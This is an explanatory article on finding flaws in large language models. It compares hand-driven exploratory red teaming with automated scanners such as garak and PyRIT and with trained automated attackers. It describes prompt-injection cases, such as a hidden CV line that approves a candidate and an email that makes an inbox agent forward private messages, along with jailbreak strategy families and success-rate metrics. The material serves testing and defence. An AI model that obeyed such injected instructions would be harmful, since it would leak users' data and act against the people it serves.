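# Finding flaws in large language models by hand: exploratory testing, the tester's model of LLM reasoning, and automated scanning

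## What an LLM tester is looking for

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text. Its developer trains it on a vast body of writing to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one, and it builds a reply by predicting one token after another. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on LLMs that have had further training. According to the catalogue of attacks on AI from NIST (2025), the US standards agency, developers typically train a model on internet text in bulk, then on a smaller set of ideal answers, and then reward it for the kind of answers people preferred. In the later rounds they also try to curb harmful replies, for instance by training the model to refuse certain requests. Many recent systems also write out intermediate steps before the final answer, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes significant gains in mathematics, coding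 and science to this technique.

Testing a large language model means giving it text and judging what comes back. Some testers do this by hand, in conversation, while others write programs that send thousands of prompts. Both look for flaws, meaning replies or actions that the developer or the business deploying the model did not want.

### One stream of text

A chatbot's user sees only the conversation, but the model receives more than that. The business that deploys it usually puts a system prompt at the front, with standing instructions about the model's role, tone and limits. The user's messages and the model's earlier replies come next. If the application retrieves documents, it adds them to the same text. If the model can call tools, such as a search engine or a calendar, the application adds their results before the model produces its next step. An LLM that works in this kind of loop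 is an agent.

An LLM receives all its input, including the system prompt, as one sequence of tokens. Developers can label the parts and train the model to give the system prompt more weight, but no mechanism enforces the difference. NIST traces many of the security weaknesses in LLM applications to this lack of separate channels for data and instructions. David C contrasts LLMs with databases in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A programmer can set up a database query so that the database never runs a customer's input as a command, but LLMs have no equivalent because underneath "there is only ever 'next token'".

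The same input can also produce different replies. At each step the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the less likely tokens come up. One different word early on can change the rest of a reply, so a model may refuse a request nine times and comply on the tenth, which makes a single test weak evidence. Developers want some of this variety. NVISO, a security firm that sells testing, points out in *Why the pentesting playbook doesn't fit* that a request to summarise meeting notes has no single correct answer. The tester therefore can't compare the reply with an expected string, and instead has to check it against a limit, such as that the summary must not contain the confidential part of the notes, however it is worded.

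### Jailbreaks, injections, leaks and misused tools

A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to do something its developer trained or instructed it not to do. Someone planning a fraud, for example, could use one to get help that the developer meant to withhold.

In a prompt injection, a third party puts text into something the model will later process, such as a web page or an email, and the model wrongly treats that text as an instruction. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses an LLM to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve the application, and the recruiter interviews the wrong person. The term dates from 2022, and people still use it in different ways. NIST calls this kind "indirect" prompt injection, and uses "direct" prompt injection for cases where the user types the overriding instruction. Keeping the term for third-party text is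 useful because it separates these attacks, in which the user is often the victim, from jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker.

Data leakage occurs when the model reveals information the person asking should not have. The information may come from the training data, the system prompt, or documents the application retrieved. The harm ranges from disclosing a stranger's phone number to losing a trade secret. NIST reports research in which a small, fixed set of queries recovered more than 60% of system prompts for certain pairings of model and dataset. Sometimes no trick is needed, and an application that should only summarise a file may recite it to a user who asks.

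Misuse of tools is the flaw that matters most for agents. An attacker who can steer the model can also use whatever tools it has permission to operate, for example to delete files or move money. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which reports the developer's own tests of the model, describes an attack on an agent that a user has asked to summarise an inbox. Hidden text in one email tells the agent to forward a month of internal messages to an outside address. If the attack works, the agent sends the messages as though the user had requested it. The same email can work on any agent that summarises an inbox containing it.

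These categories overlap. That email, for example, is a prompt injection that misuses a tool to leak data. Jailbreaks and injections are methods of attack that can cause damage such as leaks and misused tools. Verma, Krishna and colleagues (2024) note in *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* that a model can also do harm without an attacker, by inventing facts for a well-meaning user. They add that the same invention might please a novelist but ruin a legal brief. A tester therefore needs to know what the system is for before calling anything a failure.

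### The model and the application around it

Some flaws are in the model, whose training still lets it write things it shouldn't, and others are in the ordinary software around it. The location of a flaw determines who can fix it and how far it spreads. A weakness in a widely used model can appear in any product that relies on it, while a bug in one company's chat page is confined to that company.

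*Tales from the Forefront* (Ragan and Shih, 2024), an interview with a tester at the security firm Bishop Fox on an investor's website, includes an example of an application flaw. Testers could see another person's chat log by changing the session identifier, the code a website uses to recognize each visitor. The LLM played no part in this leak. In a second case, both the model and the application were at fault. A client's model could look up customer accounts in a sales database, and the application displayed the model's output as working links. The testers got the model to write a link containing every account name, which the application should not have displayed. Clicking the link sent the names to a server the testers controlled. The interview does not show how common these bugs are now, because Bishop Fox sells such tests and most of its customers' LLM projects were early versions at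 the time of the interview, in July 2024.

Testers can verify the ordinary parts of an LLM application as they would any other software. NVISO says that login checks, limits on the number of requests, and filters on input and output behave the same way every time.

Those outer parts can change a test result. Anthropic tried prompt injections on Fable 5.1 as a browsing agent in 110 test environments. At least one attack succeeded in 10 of them with the extra safeguards off, and in none with the strongest set on. A statement that "the model" resisted or failed is therefore incomplete without the configuration. The response may also come from a different model. When a filter suspects that a request concerns hacking or biology, Anthropic's service passes it to an older model, and 21 of the 29 successful attacks came in attempts where that had happened. VentureBeat, reviewing the documentation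 for an earlier Claude model in 2026, warned that the reassuring browser figure applied to Anthropic's own products with their full safeguards, and that companies connecting their own software directly to the model would not get those safeguards.

### Red teaming, penetration testing, benchmarks and scans

The term "red team" comes from war games. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the colours to a tabletop game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. In the Cold War simulations that the RAND Corporation ran for the US government, red stood for the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency adopted the idea for computer security in the 1980s. A red team came to mean a group that attacks an organisation on the organisation's behalf, using any method a real intruder might, including tricking an employee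 over the phone.

The meaning of red teaming changed when the target became a chatbot. A chatbot can fail without any break-in, by writing the wrong thing to someone who asked, so the search for harmful content became part of the job. In the interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), several practitioners described red teaming for generative AI as catching harmful output before the public sees it, while people at outsourcing firms described simulated attacks aimed at technical risks. Majumdar and colleagues think the term has become too narrow. They argue that a red team should question the whole plan, starting with whether a product needs AI at all, and that most AI red teams only test a finished model. They have a point about the term's history, but the narrower usage is the common one, and it still means attacking a system with its owner's interests in mind.

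Penetration testing is more restricted, because the owner authorises a search for exploitable flaws and agrees its scope in advance, for example one customer-service assistant and the systems it can reach. For an LLM product, the scope normally includes the application as well as the model. Red teams may also test the whole product, and *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's account of its own work, treats testing the whole product as the main difference between red teaming and safety benchmarks.

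A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models or track one model over time. In automated scanning, a program also runs prepared prompts and scores the replies, but its purpose is to list a particular system's failures for its owner. Verma and colleagues compare benchmarking to the way programmers rerun a suite of old tests after each change to check that nothing has broken. They compare red teaming to finding a new bug and writing the test for it.

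Automation has blurred this division. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes systems made up of an attacking model, a target and a judge that decides whether the attack worked. An attacking program that reads the target's replies and adapts its next attempt is better called an "automated attacker" than a "scanner", because it does more than replay a list. Product names don't reliably show which kind of tool a product is, because the field uses several of these terms as synonyms.

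### Counting successes

Most quantitative claims about LLM testing rest on the attack success rate. The term is ambiguous because it can mean the share of attempts, scenarios or testers that succeed.

Suppose twenty people make fifty attempts each, choosing freely among ten scenarios. A scenario is one situation with one goal, such as getting an email agent to forward a private message. One person succeeds ten times, always in the same scenario, and nobody else succeeds. The success rate can correctly be given as 1% of attempts, 10% of scenarios or 5% of testers. The first figure measures how often the defence fails per attempt, the second what share of situations have a hole that somebody found, and the third what share of these people could find one.

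Anthropic's browser test gives figures for two of the units. The attacker had ten attempts in each of 110 scenarios and succeeded 29 times, which is 2.64% of attempts. Those successes fell in only 10 scenarios, or 9.1% of them. The second rate can't be calculated from the first because it depends on how the successes are distributed. If every scenario had been equally easy to attack, a 2.64% success rate over ten attempts would have produced at least one success in about 26 of them.

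The choice of unit can even reverse a ranking. When Anthropic tested agents that operate a computer's screen and mouse, without extra safeguards and with 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, Fable 5.1 gave way twice, in two different scenarios. The company's Opus 5 gave way five times, all in one scenario. Fable 5.1 looks better per attempt and Opus 5 looks better per scenario. (Anthropic regards the difference in attempts as noise, and with numbers this small the scenario difference deserves no more trust.)

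Scenario rates also depend on how many tries the attacker gets. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With a 1% chance per try, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 98%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a published comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and another 31%. The first method was scored on the best of 392 replies to each request, and the second on a single reply. They also ran an experiment with no jailbreak. They put 160 plain requests to a small Llama 2 model fifty times each, at a high temperature, and got at least one reply that counted as a success for 83% of the requests. An earlier study, with one try per request and a different judge, had reported 31% for the same model.

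Testers could avoid much of this confusion by stating the unit and the number of tries. Developers don't reliably do so, and some publish a different kind of number. VentureBeat found that OpenAI had reported a robustness score of 0.963 against known attacks on one type of connection. That score can't be compared directly with Anthropic's figure from the same period, which was that 31.5% of attempts succeeded against its unprotected browser agent.

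### What people disagree about

Whether skilled people or programs find more flaws is an open question with commercial stakes, since firms sell both, and the answer can depend on which unit a study counts. A related dispute is whether they find the same flaws. A scanner that found only what a person would find would only save labour, but if the two lists barely overlap, an owner who pays for only one is missing flaws.

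Testers also disagree about whether they need a theory of how the target gets from input to output, or whether persistence and a large stock of known tricks are enough. One successful attack shows that a flaw exists, at least in that configuration, but failure is harder to interpret. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, discussed a challenge in which 6,000 attempts to extract a secret from an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 had failed. He took this as a sign that training against injection is working, but still advised against deploying any system in which a successful injection could do irreversible damage.

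## The case for people exploring by hand

Supporters of testing by hand argue that the best next test depends on what the last one revealed, so testers who fix all their tests in advance can't use what they learn along the way. Software testers have developed this idea since the 1980s under the name exploratory testing, and people who probe chatbots often work the same way without using the term.

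### Exploratory testing in ordinary software

Cem Kaner coined the term "exploratory testing" as the opposite of scripted testing, in which someone writes down beforehand what the tester should do and what should happen. Kaner barely described the practice at first, according to a history on the website of Satisfice, fellow tester James Bach's firm. Bach had reached a similar view as a test manager, after seeing improvised testing find bugs that heavily scripted testing missed. Bach (2003) reports in *Exploratory Testing Explained* that his colleagues came to prefer the definition "simultaneous learning, test design, and test execution". He compares it to a jigsaw puzzle, where each glance at a piece is a small test, the result affects which piece to try next, and nobody would write out all the comparisons beforehand. Bach treats exploration as a matter of degree and thinks most projects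 need some scripts as well.

He objects to scripts mainly because repeating a test that found nothing will usually reveal less than running a new one. This objection is weaker for LLMs, because their replies vary from run to run and the developer may have changed the model since the last run.

Kaner (2006), in *The Nature of Exploratory Testing*, also objects that scripts narrow the tester's attention. A tester following a script compares only the results it lists, and so misses bugs that show up elsewhere. Its author also writes it early, when nobody knows much about the product or its risks. Kaner accepts that scripts suit a factory, where an inspector checks each item against a trusted design, but software testing checks the design itself. A design fault affects every copy, and looking for the same fault repeatedly won't uncover others.

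Exploratory testing doesn't have to be manual, however. Kaner's main example comes from Telenova, which made office phone systems in the 1980s. A stockbroker reported that phones kept crashing at busy times, although each function worked on its own and the team had tested every line of code. The team traced the crashes to the queue for calls on hold. They suspected that long sequences of events would trigger other bugs too, so they built a simulator that sent long chains of random events to the system's 100 phones. After each run, programmers and testers tried to reproduce the failures, fixed what they could and chose what to examine next. Kaner calls this a classic case of exploratory testing. It was exploratory because people changed the tests as they learned, even though a machine ran them.

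The evidence that exploration beats scripts is mostly professional opinion. Bach, who teaches courses in exploratory testing, says it can be orders of magnitude more productive in some situations, but he gives no measurements. *A Decision Support Method for Recommending Degrees of Exploration in Exploratory Testing* (2017) used practitioners' ratings to recommend how to divide testing time. One recommendation assigned 21% of the time to fully scripted testing, mostly for checking requirements and reproducing known defects. The practitioners rated testing with more exploration higher for finding unknown defects. *Exploratory Testing* (2017) used focus groups at four Swedish companies, where participants rewrote an existing test at several levels of exploration. Most of them had more than twenty years' experience, but the companies had chosen them partly for their interest in the method. Neither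 paper establishes how many more bugs exploration finds.

### Charters and timed sessions

Exploratory testing used to be called "ad hoc" testing, which many people took to mean careless. Its advocates responded by writing charters, which state the purpose of a period of testing and perhaps some tactics, but leave the individual tests to the tester. In one of James Bach's examples, for a program that helps people make decisions, the tester has to check every claim in the manual. In another, the tester has to find out whether a saved file can be corrupted, and how anyone would know.

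*Session-Based Test Management* (Jonathan Bach, 2000) describes how Bach and his brother James kept track of a team of exploratory testers. They divided the work into sessions of about ninety minutes, without email or meetings, each with its own charter. Testers could leave the charter to follow up an unexpected problem, but they had to report how much time they spent doing so. At the end of each session, the testers filled in a sheet with their notes, the bugs, open questions, and the proportion of time spent on testing, investigating bugs and setting up. A manager then went through the sheet with them.

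The sheets let a manager measure improvised work. Jonathan Bach had expected about three sessions per tester per day, but two months of records showed an average of two, with only about a third of working time spent on testing. The system was hard work for the manager, though. When the team tried dropping the debriefings, the sheets deteriorated and the numbers became meaningless. Bach also warns that without debriefings, testers drift towards whatever they find fun to test.

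A session sheet for an LLM would need more detail than the one in his example, which was for a map program. It should record the exact wording of the prompt, the model version, the system prompt, the temperature and the number of repeats.

### How a tester works through a chatbot

In SecurityWeek's *Hacker Conversations*, Joey Melo, a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike, describes how he approaches an unfamiliar bot. He first asks about its role and what it can help with, to learn how it normally behaves. Then he asks for things near the edge of that role and reads the refusals closely to see whether the subject is outside the bot's knowledge or the request breaks a rule. If a rule is the obstacle, he changes the context of the request and checks whether the answer changes. When an idea fails, he does some research and tries again.

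Suppose a shop's assistant should always quote a refund period of 30 days, and a tester wants to know whether it ever gets this wrong. Plain questions get the right answer ten times out of ten, but a long message that mentions a gift gets "60 days". Perhaps the word "gift" made the application retrieve a different policy, or perhaps the model fails to apply the rule in long messages. The tester sends an equally long message without the gift. If the answer returns to 30 days, the first guess is more likely, and a short message about a gift would test it further. The tester runs each version several times, each time in a new conversation so that earlier messages don't affect the result. The tester also records the wording, the settings and the number of right and wrong answers, which a developer needs to reproduce the fault and confirm that a change has fixed it.

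James Bach advises testers to keep observation apart from inference. A tester who sees "60 days" in a reply has only inferred that the model misread the policy, and if they write that down as a fact, they may stop looking for the real cause. Bach also thinks explorers have to be more observant than people following a script, who only need to check what the script specifies. Someone checking refund periods by hand might notice that the assistant had also promised free return postage, which a program searching for "30 days" would miss.

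### What early red teamers told interviewers

For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who attacked chatbots and asked them how and why they did it. The interviews took place by video in December 2022 and January 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT. The researchers began with the most active people in online discussions of jailbreaks and asked each one for more names. The group included professional red teamers, academics, an artist, a game designer and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm. Most participants were men. The researchers also approached twelve practitioners who weren't men, and four of them agreed to take part. The interviews lasted just under an hour on average, and many participants shared their screens to demonstrate an attack.

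The authors named the activity LLM red teaming and gave it five defining characteristics. Red teamers look for the model's limits, mean no harm, work manually, depend on a community that shares its discoveries, and have an "alchemist mindset", meaning that they mix things and see what happens without claiming to know why. This list partly reflects how the authors chose participants. They were interested in people who wrote their own prompts, and they recruited people who published their results. The interviews therefore can't show that red teaming has to be manual, or that most people who attack chatbots mean no harm.

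Participants described 12 strategies and 35 techniques, which the researchers sorted into five families. Roughly, these are language (changing the form of the text), rhetoric (borrowing ways of persuading people), possible worlds (imagining a world with different rules), fictionalizing (using a familiar genre or role) and stratagems (taking advantage of how the software generates replies). Developers had blocked many of the individual techniques before the final version of the paper appeared, but the researchers expected the broader strategies to last longer.

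Most of the non-professionals estimated that an attack took between 15 minutes and an afternoon, or occasionally a day if they meant to write it up. They usually planned the attack while carrying it out. This is close to Bach's idea of exploratory testing, although Inie and colleagues drew on Donald Schön, a theorist of professional practice, rather than on software testing. Few had a definite stopping point other than when the output seemed good enough.

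Some participants were more systematic. One drew up a grid with methods of attack along one side and characteristics such as race, gender and age along the other, then tested the combinations to see where the model failed more often. Others wrote the model's system prompt themselves, so they could check whether any instructions it appeared to reveal were real. Another criticised people who regenerate the reply to a single prompt a hundred times, get 12 toxic answers and announce that the model is "12% toxic". That figure measures how often one prompt succeeds, and a different prompt could give a very different number.

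Most participants had no organised way to store their prompts or the replies, and many said they should have one. They kept notes in scattered files or in their heads, and the community shared its knowledge through screenshots. A screenshot can show that something happened once, but it rarely includes the settings another person would need to repeat it. Testers of ordinary software had solved much of this problem two decades earlier by using session sheets.

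Inie and colleagues think an automated process would lose part of the craft, because testers rely on experience they can't fully put into words. Inie and co-author Derczynski have also helped to build an automated scanner, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate this. But their study didn't compare people with programs, and it took place when models were unusually easy to provoke into misbehaving. When asked whether any model could be provoked, one participant couldn't think of a failed attempt. By 2026 failed attempts were easy to find, and Willison discussed a case with 6,000 of them.

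### Anthropic's crowdworkers

Both enthusiasts and hired workers can test models by hand. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) hired 324 people in the United States, most of them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. These crowdworkers made 38,961 attacks on Anthropic's models, each a conversation, usually of one to four turns. The company told them to make the assistant behave badly and left the method largely to them. Each worker first wrote a short description of their plan, which served as a kind of charter. At every turn the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. This gave them two chances per turn to catch a bad reply and produced data for training the models to avoid such replies.

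Anthropic had found in earlier work that a simple safeguard made its models less toxic on a fixed set of prompts. The safeguard placed examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation before the user's text. It made no discernible difference against the crowdworkers, which is one of the better arguments for live testing. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that the fixed prompts may have been less adversarial than people who could respond to what the model wrote. Whatever the reason, a company that had relied on the fixed test could have trusted a safeguard that did little against a determined user. Training the model with rewards based on people's preferences did make larger models harder to attack.

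The experiment also exposed weaknesses in using a crowd. About 15% of the workers made 80% of the attacks, and some workers were much better at attacking the models than others. Workers earned more by finishing more tasks, which encouraged a few to repeat one template with different words filled in. None of the attacks concerned computer code, although the models' training data included some. In informal tests, Anthropic's staff found a class of successful attacks that was missing from the crowd's data.

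Workers rated about 35% of their attacks as successful, but it isn't clear how far to trust those ratings. For a sample of 1,000 conversations, Anthropic asked three other people to judge the result. Agreement between the attacker and the three reviewers was 0.32, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure. Some of the disagreement was probably unavoidable, because Anthropic had deliberately not defined "harmful". Attacks on specialist subjects were also hard to judge, since a worker without training in chemistry can't tell whether dangerous-looking instructions would work.

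### What professionals add

Microsoft's account of red teaming 100 products draws eight lessons from the work, several of which support using human testers. The first is to understand what a system can do and where its owner will use it, which takes some judgement about the business and its customers. Another is that an attacker doesn't need to compute gradients, which researchers calculate from a model's internal numbers to search for effective attack text. Someone typing into the ordinary chat window can often do enough damage. Microsoft's team also thinks automation helps to cover more of the possible risks, but calls human involvement crucial. People bring knowledge of specialist subjects and other cultures, and they can judge how a reply might affect someone in distress. The account is a company's description of its own work and has no comparison group, though it draws on many real products.

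Melo's career suggests that the work can take a lot of practice. He was a penetration tester who taught himself about AI in his spare time. In March 2025 he entered a contest run by the security firm Pangea and spent a month alternating between attempts and research until he had won every level. Pangea, which CrowdStrike later bought, hired him that June. He also solved all 39 challenges in another competition, HackAPrompt 2.0.

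Melo's work now goes beyond jailbreaks. His checklist of about 15 basic issues includes data poisoning, where someone plants false information in the material a model learns from. A tester outside the company can't inspect that material, so Melo supplies false claims and checks whether they turn up later in the bot's answers. This may take days or weeks, and the tester has to remember what to look for. Melo says jailbreaking has become far harder in two years, and that tricks that once took a sentence now require long, carefully built contexts. He sees this as a reason to keep learning the craft, though he also earns his living from it.

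### Pay and working conditions

Many of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed attacked models without pay, out of curiosity or for fun, and some hoped it would get them a job. Anthropic paid crowdworkers on Mechanical Turk between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations. They could complete at least two sets an hour, which brought their pay to at least California's minimum wage at the time. Anthropic paid workers from Upwork, another marketplace, $20 an hour.

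The job can involve reading a lot of unpleasant text. Before the study, Anthropic's researchers consulted people who work in content moderation. The researchers warned workers about what they might see and let them choose topics they could tolerate. Those who reviewed other workers' conversations could preview a harmful passage and skip it, and they shared a chat channel with one another and the research staff. In an optional survey, these reviewers reported low levels of negative emotion and said they found the task fun. The findings are encouraging, but they come from people who volunteered for the task, worked part-time and could avoid the worst subjects. A full-time tester assigned to child abuse or suicide may not have that choice.

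### Contests and alliances in 2026

Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh company that tests models for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, runs the best-funded public contest in these sources. Its October competition offered $300,000 in prizes, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, Fortune, 2026). Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored it. Contestants tried prompt injections on AI agents, and new scenarios appeared every week until November 2. The company provides simulated environments so that successful attacks do no damage outside them. A person has to stay in charge of each agent under test, and Gray Swan bars anyone who ignores an agent that misbehaves. In its private contests, vetted testers sign confidentiality agreements and sometimes work on models without their usual safeguards.

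In July, Microsoft announced its External Red Team Alliance in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026). Microsoft argues that no single internal team has all the languages, regional knowledge and technical expertise needed to find the most serious failures. The alliance consists of gifts to 18 university laboratories on six continents and a network of specialists who can take part in tests directly.

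The gifts are fairly small and don't necessarily pay for manual testing. Pistorius (2026) reports that Emily Tseng's laboratory at the University of Washington received $25,000, which it can spend as it chooses on AI safety, security and related research. NYU (2026) announced the same amount for its Alignment Research Group, for work on longer-term concerns about highly capable systems. The specialist network is closer to what supporters of hand testing have in mind, although Microsoft's announcement doesn't give its size or any results.

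### Speed, cost and rare skill

Ganguli and colleagues called manual testing expensive and possibly slow at scale. At the rates Anthropic paid on Mechanical Turk, each attack cost between $1.50 and $1.90 in wages, so all 38,961 would have cost roughly $58,000 to $74,000, before the marketplace's fees and the researchers' time. This is a lot for a small firm that wants to check a customer-service bot, but little for a company training a frontier model. Skilled testers cost more per hour, and a month of their work may not produce a finding.

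Supporters reply that people need to make a discovery only once. James Bach suspects that most formal test procedures began as exploration, and he recommends exploring to write new scripts or improve old ones. Anthropic used its crowdworkers' choices to train a program that scores how harmful a reply is, then used that program to make its models safer. In both cases people did the slow work and software reused the result. The argument is weaker where attacks go out of date quickly, as many of those in the interview study did, but testers can still rerun an old attack to check whether an update has brought back a flaw.

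The shortage of skilled people is harder to answer. Kahn reports that contestants in Gray Swan's first contest, which opened in September 2024, could usually jailbreak even the best-defended models within about a day, and that the top performer was a lawyer from Melbourne with a talent for tricking models. Testing agents takes more technical knowledge, because the attacker may have to set up web pages or other material for the agent to find. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, says fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. The company's online community still has about 15,000 members, but he says that is only because the company works to keep them interested.

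Fredrikson also thinks an undergraduate with no technical background could become fairly competent without years of experience, and Gray Swan now offers beginners' challenges and training certificates. He has a business reason to welcome newcomers, but Inie and colleagues cite a study of 92 people in which users without special training jailbroke LLMs, although those who rated their own knowledge higher tended to do better. Bach similarly thought that unskilled testers of ordinary software, given a good charter and proper supervision, could find things a script would not have covered.

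Supervision takes time too, as Jonathan Bach found, and people choose what to look at partly by what interests them. For this reason, the explorers themselves leave some jobs to scripts. James Bach would use a script where a test has to run identically every time, where an outsider must approve the procedure, or where feedback is so slow or expensive that the tester can't learn much from one attempt before making the next.

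## The case for automated scanning and automated attackers

Supporters of automation argue that LLMs have greatly increased the amount of work suited to scripts, because a tester must ask the same question many times and repeat this after each update. A large company may also have dozens of products to check. Microsoft's red team had tested more than 100 in over 80 operations by October 2024. According to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, the number of products and the widening range of risks had made fully manual testing impractical. The team kept its human testers but gave them software to run tests at scale, which also helped them estimate the likelihood of a particular failure.

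Automated attacks cost little per attempt. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used an LLM to write half a million test questions for a chatbot. At the rates Anthropic paid on Mechanical Turk, half a million attacks would have cost $750,000 to $950,000 in wages, although Anthropic's workers held a conversation for each attack, which took more work than writing one question.

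The newest argument concerns training, because developers teach a model to resist attacks partly by exposing it to many of them. *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of its own automated attacker, argues that exercises with human testers produce valuable examples but can't supply the volume and variety that training requires. A model trained on a small set of attacks can learn to resist those and still fail against a different approach.

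A scanner can do the repeating and counting, but producing new attacks in quantity takes an automated attacker.

### The parts of a scanner

The chip company NVIDIA develops garak, a free scanner for LLMs. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (*garak*, 2024) modelled it on Nmap, a program that explores a computer network by sending messages and analysing the replies. It was still current in September 2026, when *Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, 2026) introduced it to developers on the website of the software company Red Hat. Microsoft's red team built the toolkit PyRIT for its own work and then released it. PyRIT's parts are similar to garak's but have different names (Microsoft, *User Guide*).

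| Job | garak | PyRIT |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the test prompts | Probes | Seed datasets |
| Connect to the system under test | Generators | Targets |
| Vary the prompts | Buffs | Converters |
| Score the replies | Detectors | Scorers |
| Run the tests | Harness | Attacks and scenarios |
| Keep the results | Report log and hit log | Database |

Each garak probe looks for one kind of flaw and may send thousands of prompts. The harness passes them to a generator, which can be a commercial model, a model on the tester's own computer or any other program that takes and returns text. A buff can first paraphrase the prompts, or translate them into another language and back, in case the target only recognises an attack in its usual wording.

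Detectors then score the replies. The simplest ones search for a telltale phrase. Another looks up the software packages that the model recommended in a public index to check that they exist, because an attacker could register a missing name and put malicious code there. Detecting toxic or misleading replies requires judgement about language, so for those garak uses classifiers, which are models trained to sort text into categories. The program logs every prompt, reply and score, keeps a separate log of the hits, and produces a summary with the most successful probes at the top. Users can group the results according to several published lists of risks, which changes the headline figures.

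Microsoft describes the simplest PyRIT test as an attack that takes a prompt, runs it through converters, sends it to a target and scores the result. Users can stack several converters or have an LLM do the scoring. PyRIT also includes multi-turn attacks and a graphical interface for manual testing, so it is more of a toolkit than a scanner.

Scanners are particularly useful for giving several models the same test. *Weakest Link in the Chain* (2025) used 35 garak probes to compare models that write out their reasoning with models that don't, covering 210 combinations of model and probe with three samples of each. Two testers who each spent an afternoon exploring a different model couldn't have compared them as directly. But the choice of probes still affects the result. Seventeen of the 35 were variants of one well-known role-play jailbreak, so an average over all the probes would depend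 heavily on how each model handled that family. Three samples can also easily miss a flaw, because a prompt that works one time in ten will fail three times in a row 73% of the time.

### What a fixed list misses

Derczynski and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed plan makes an audit brittle and covers only a small part of what a user might type. Lists of prompts also become outdated. Once a list is public, developers can train their models to handle it, or it can end up in the training data by accident. Scores then improve while fewer of the prompts resemble what attackers currently do.

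A scanner with a fixed list can't follow up a hint in a reply. Its phrase searches find only the failures whoever wrote them anticipated.

When its developers described it in 2024, garak had only English probes and didn't test the software around the model, so it would have missed the chat logs that Bishop Fox's testers opened by changing a session identifier. Derczynski and colleagues think treating garak's results as a benchmark would be pointless, since users choose different probes for different purposes and a failure in one application may be harmless in another. They intended garak's report to inform a person's assessment, and they included an adaptive probe to make up for some of what the stored prompts miss.

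### Attackers that learn from replies

An automated attacker works in a loop. It proposes an input, the target replies, a judge scores the reply, and the attacker uses the result to produce its next attempt.

In the basic system described by Perez and colleagues, one LLM, the attacker, wrote questions, a chatbot answered them, and a classifier flagged offensive answers. Half a million questions produced 18,444 offensive answers, or 3.7%. The researchers then used those results to improve the attacker. They put successful questions into its prompt as examples, trained it to imitate them, and finally used reinforcement learning, which trains a model to make high-reward outputs more likely.

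The reward was −log(1 − *r*), where *r* is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the answer was offensive. With natural logarithms, the reward is about 0.7 when *r* is 0.5 and 4.6 when *r* is 0.99, so the attacker gains most from answers that the classifier rates as almost certainly offensive. The most successful version got an offensive answer to more than 40% of its questions. However, the attacker adapted only during training and could not revise a question within a conversation.

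The adaptive probe in garak holds a conversation with the model it tests. Its developers trained GPT-2, an old and fairly weak model, on conversations in which Anthropic's crowdworkers had provoked a bad reply. The probe got toxic replies from all seven models they tried, at rates from 1.0% for GPT-3.5 to 26.7% for OPT 6.7B. The developers warn that many models have already been trained on those conversations as examples of what to avoid, so they designed garak to save its successful attempts, which can help to retrain the attacker.

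Offensive language was a convenient target because classifiers for it already existed. Agents can fail in other ways, for example by writing malware or sending private data to a stranger, and an attacker whose reward comes from a general content classifier may learn only to provoke swearing. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) describes how to train an attacker that accepts a goal in ordinary language. A large LLM first expands the goal into specific examples, ways to disguise the request, and a rubric for judging success. A much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then writes the attacks, and a judge LLM applies the rubric to the target's replies. The reward is lowest for output that can't be parsed as an attack, slightly higher for a valid attack that fails, and high for one that succeeds.

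The NVIDIA researchers held some goals out of training and used garak's detectors to score attempts to achieve them. The trained attackers did better than the original Qwen3-8B on these goals too, which suggests that they had learned something more general than how to satisfy the rubrics. Both the training goals and the held-out goals came from garak's catalogue, so this is weaker evidence about harms that nobody has catalogued.

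### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

OpenAI announced GPT-Red in July 2026. The company made it by training GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, to attack other models. Within a session, GPT-Red can try an attack on the target, see how the target responds, and revise the attack before submitting a final version. Training then changes the model itself, so it attacks better from the start of later sessions.

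In the technical paper *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker does better when it can revise its attempts. They gave an attacker without the special training a fixed number of queries to the target. It broke a larger share of the scenarios when it could build on earlier replies than when its attempts were independent, and the advantage was clearest when it had many queries. An adaptive attacker's success therefore comes only partly from the number of attempts it makes.

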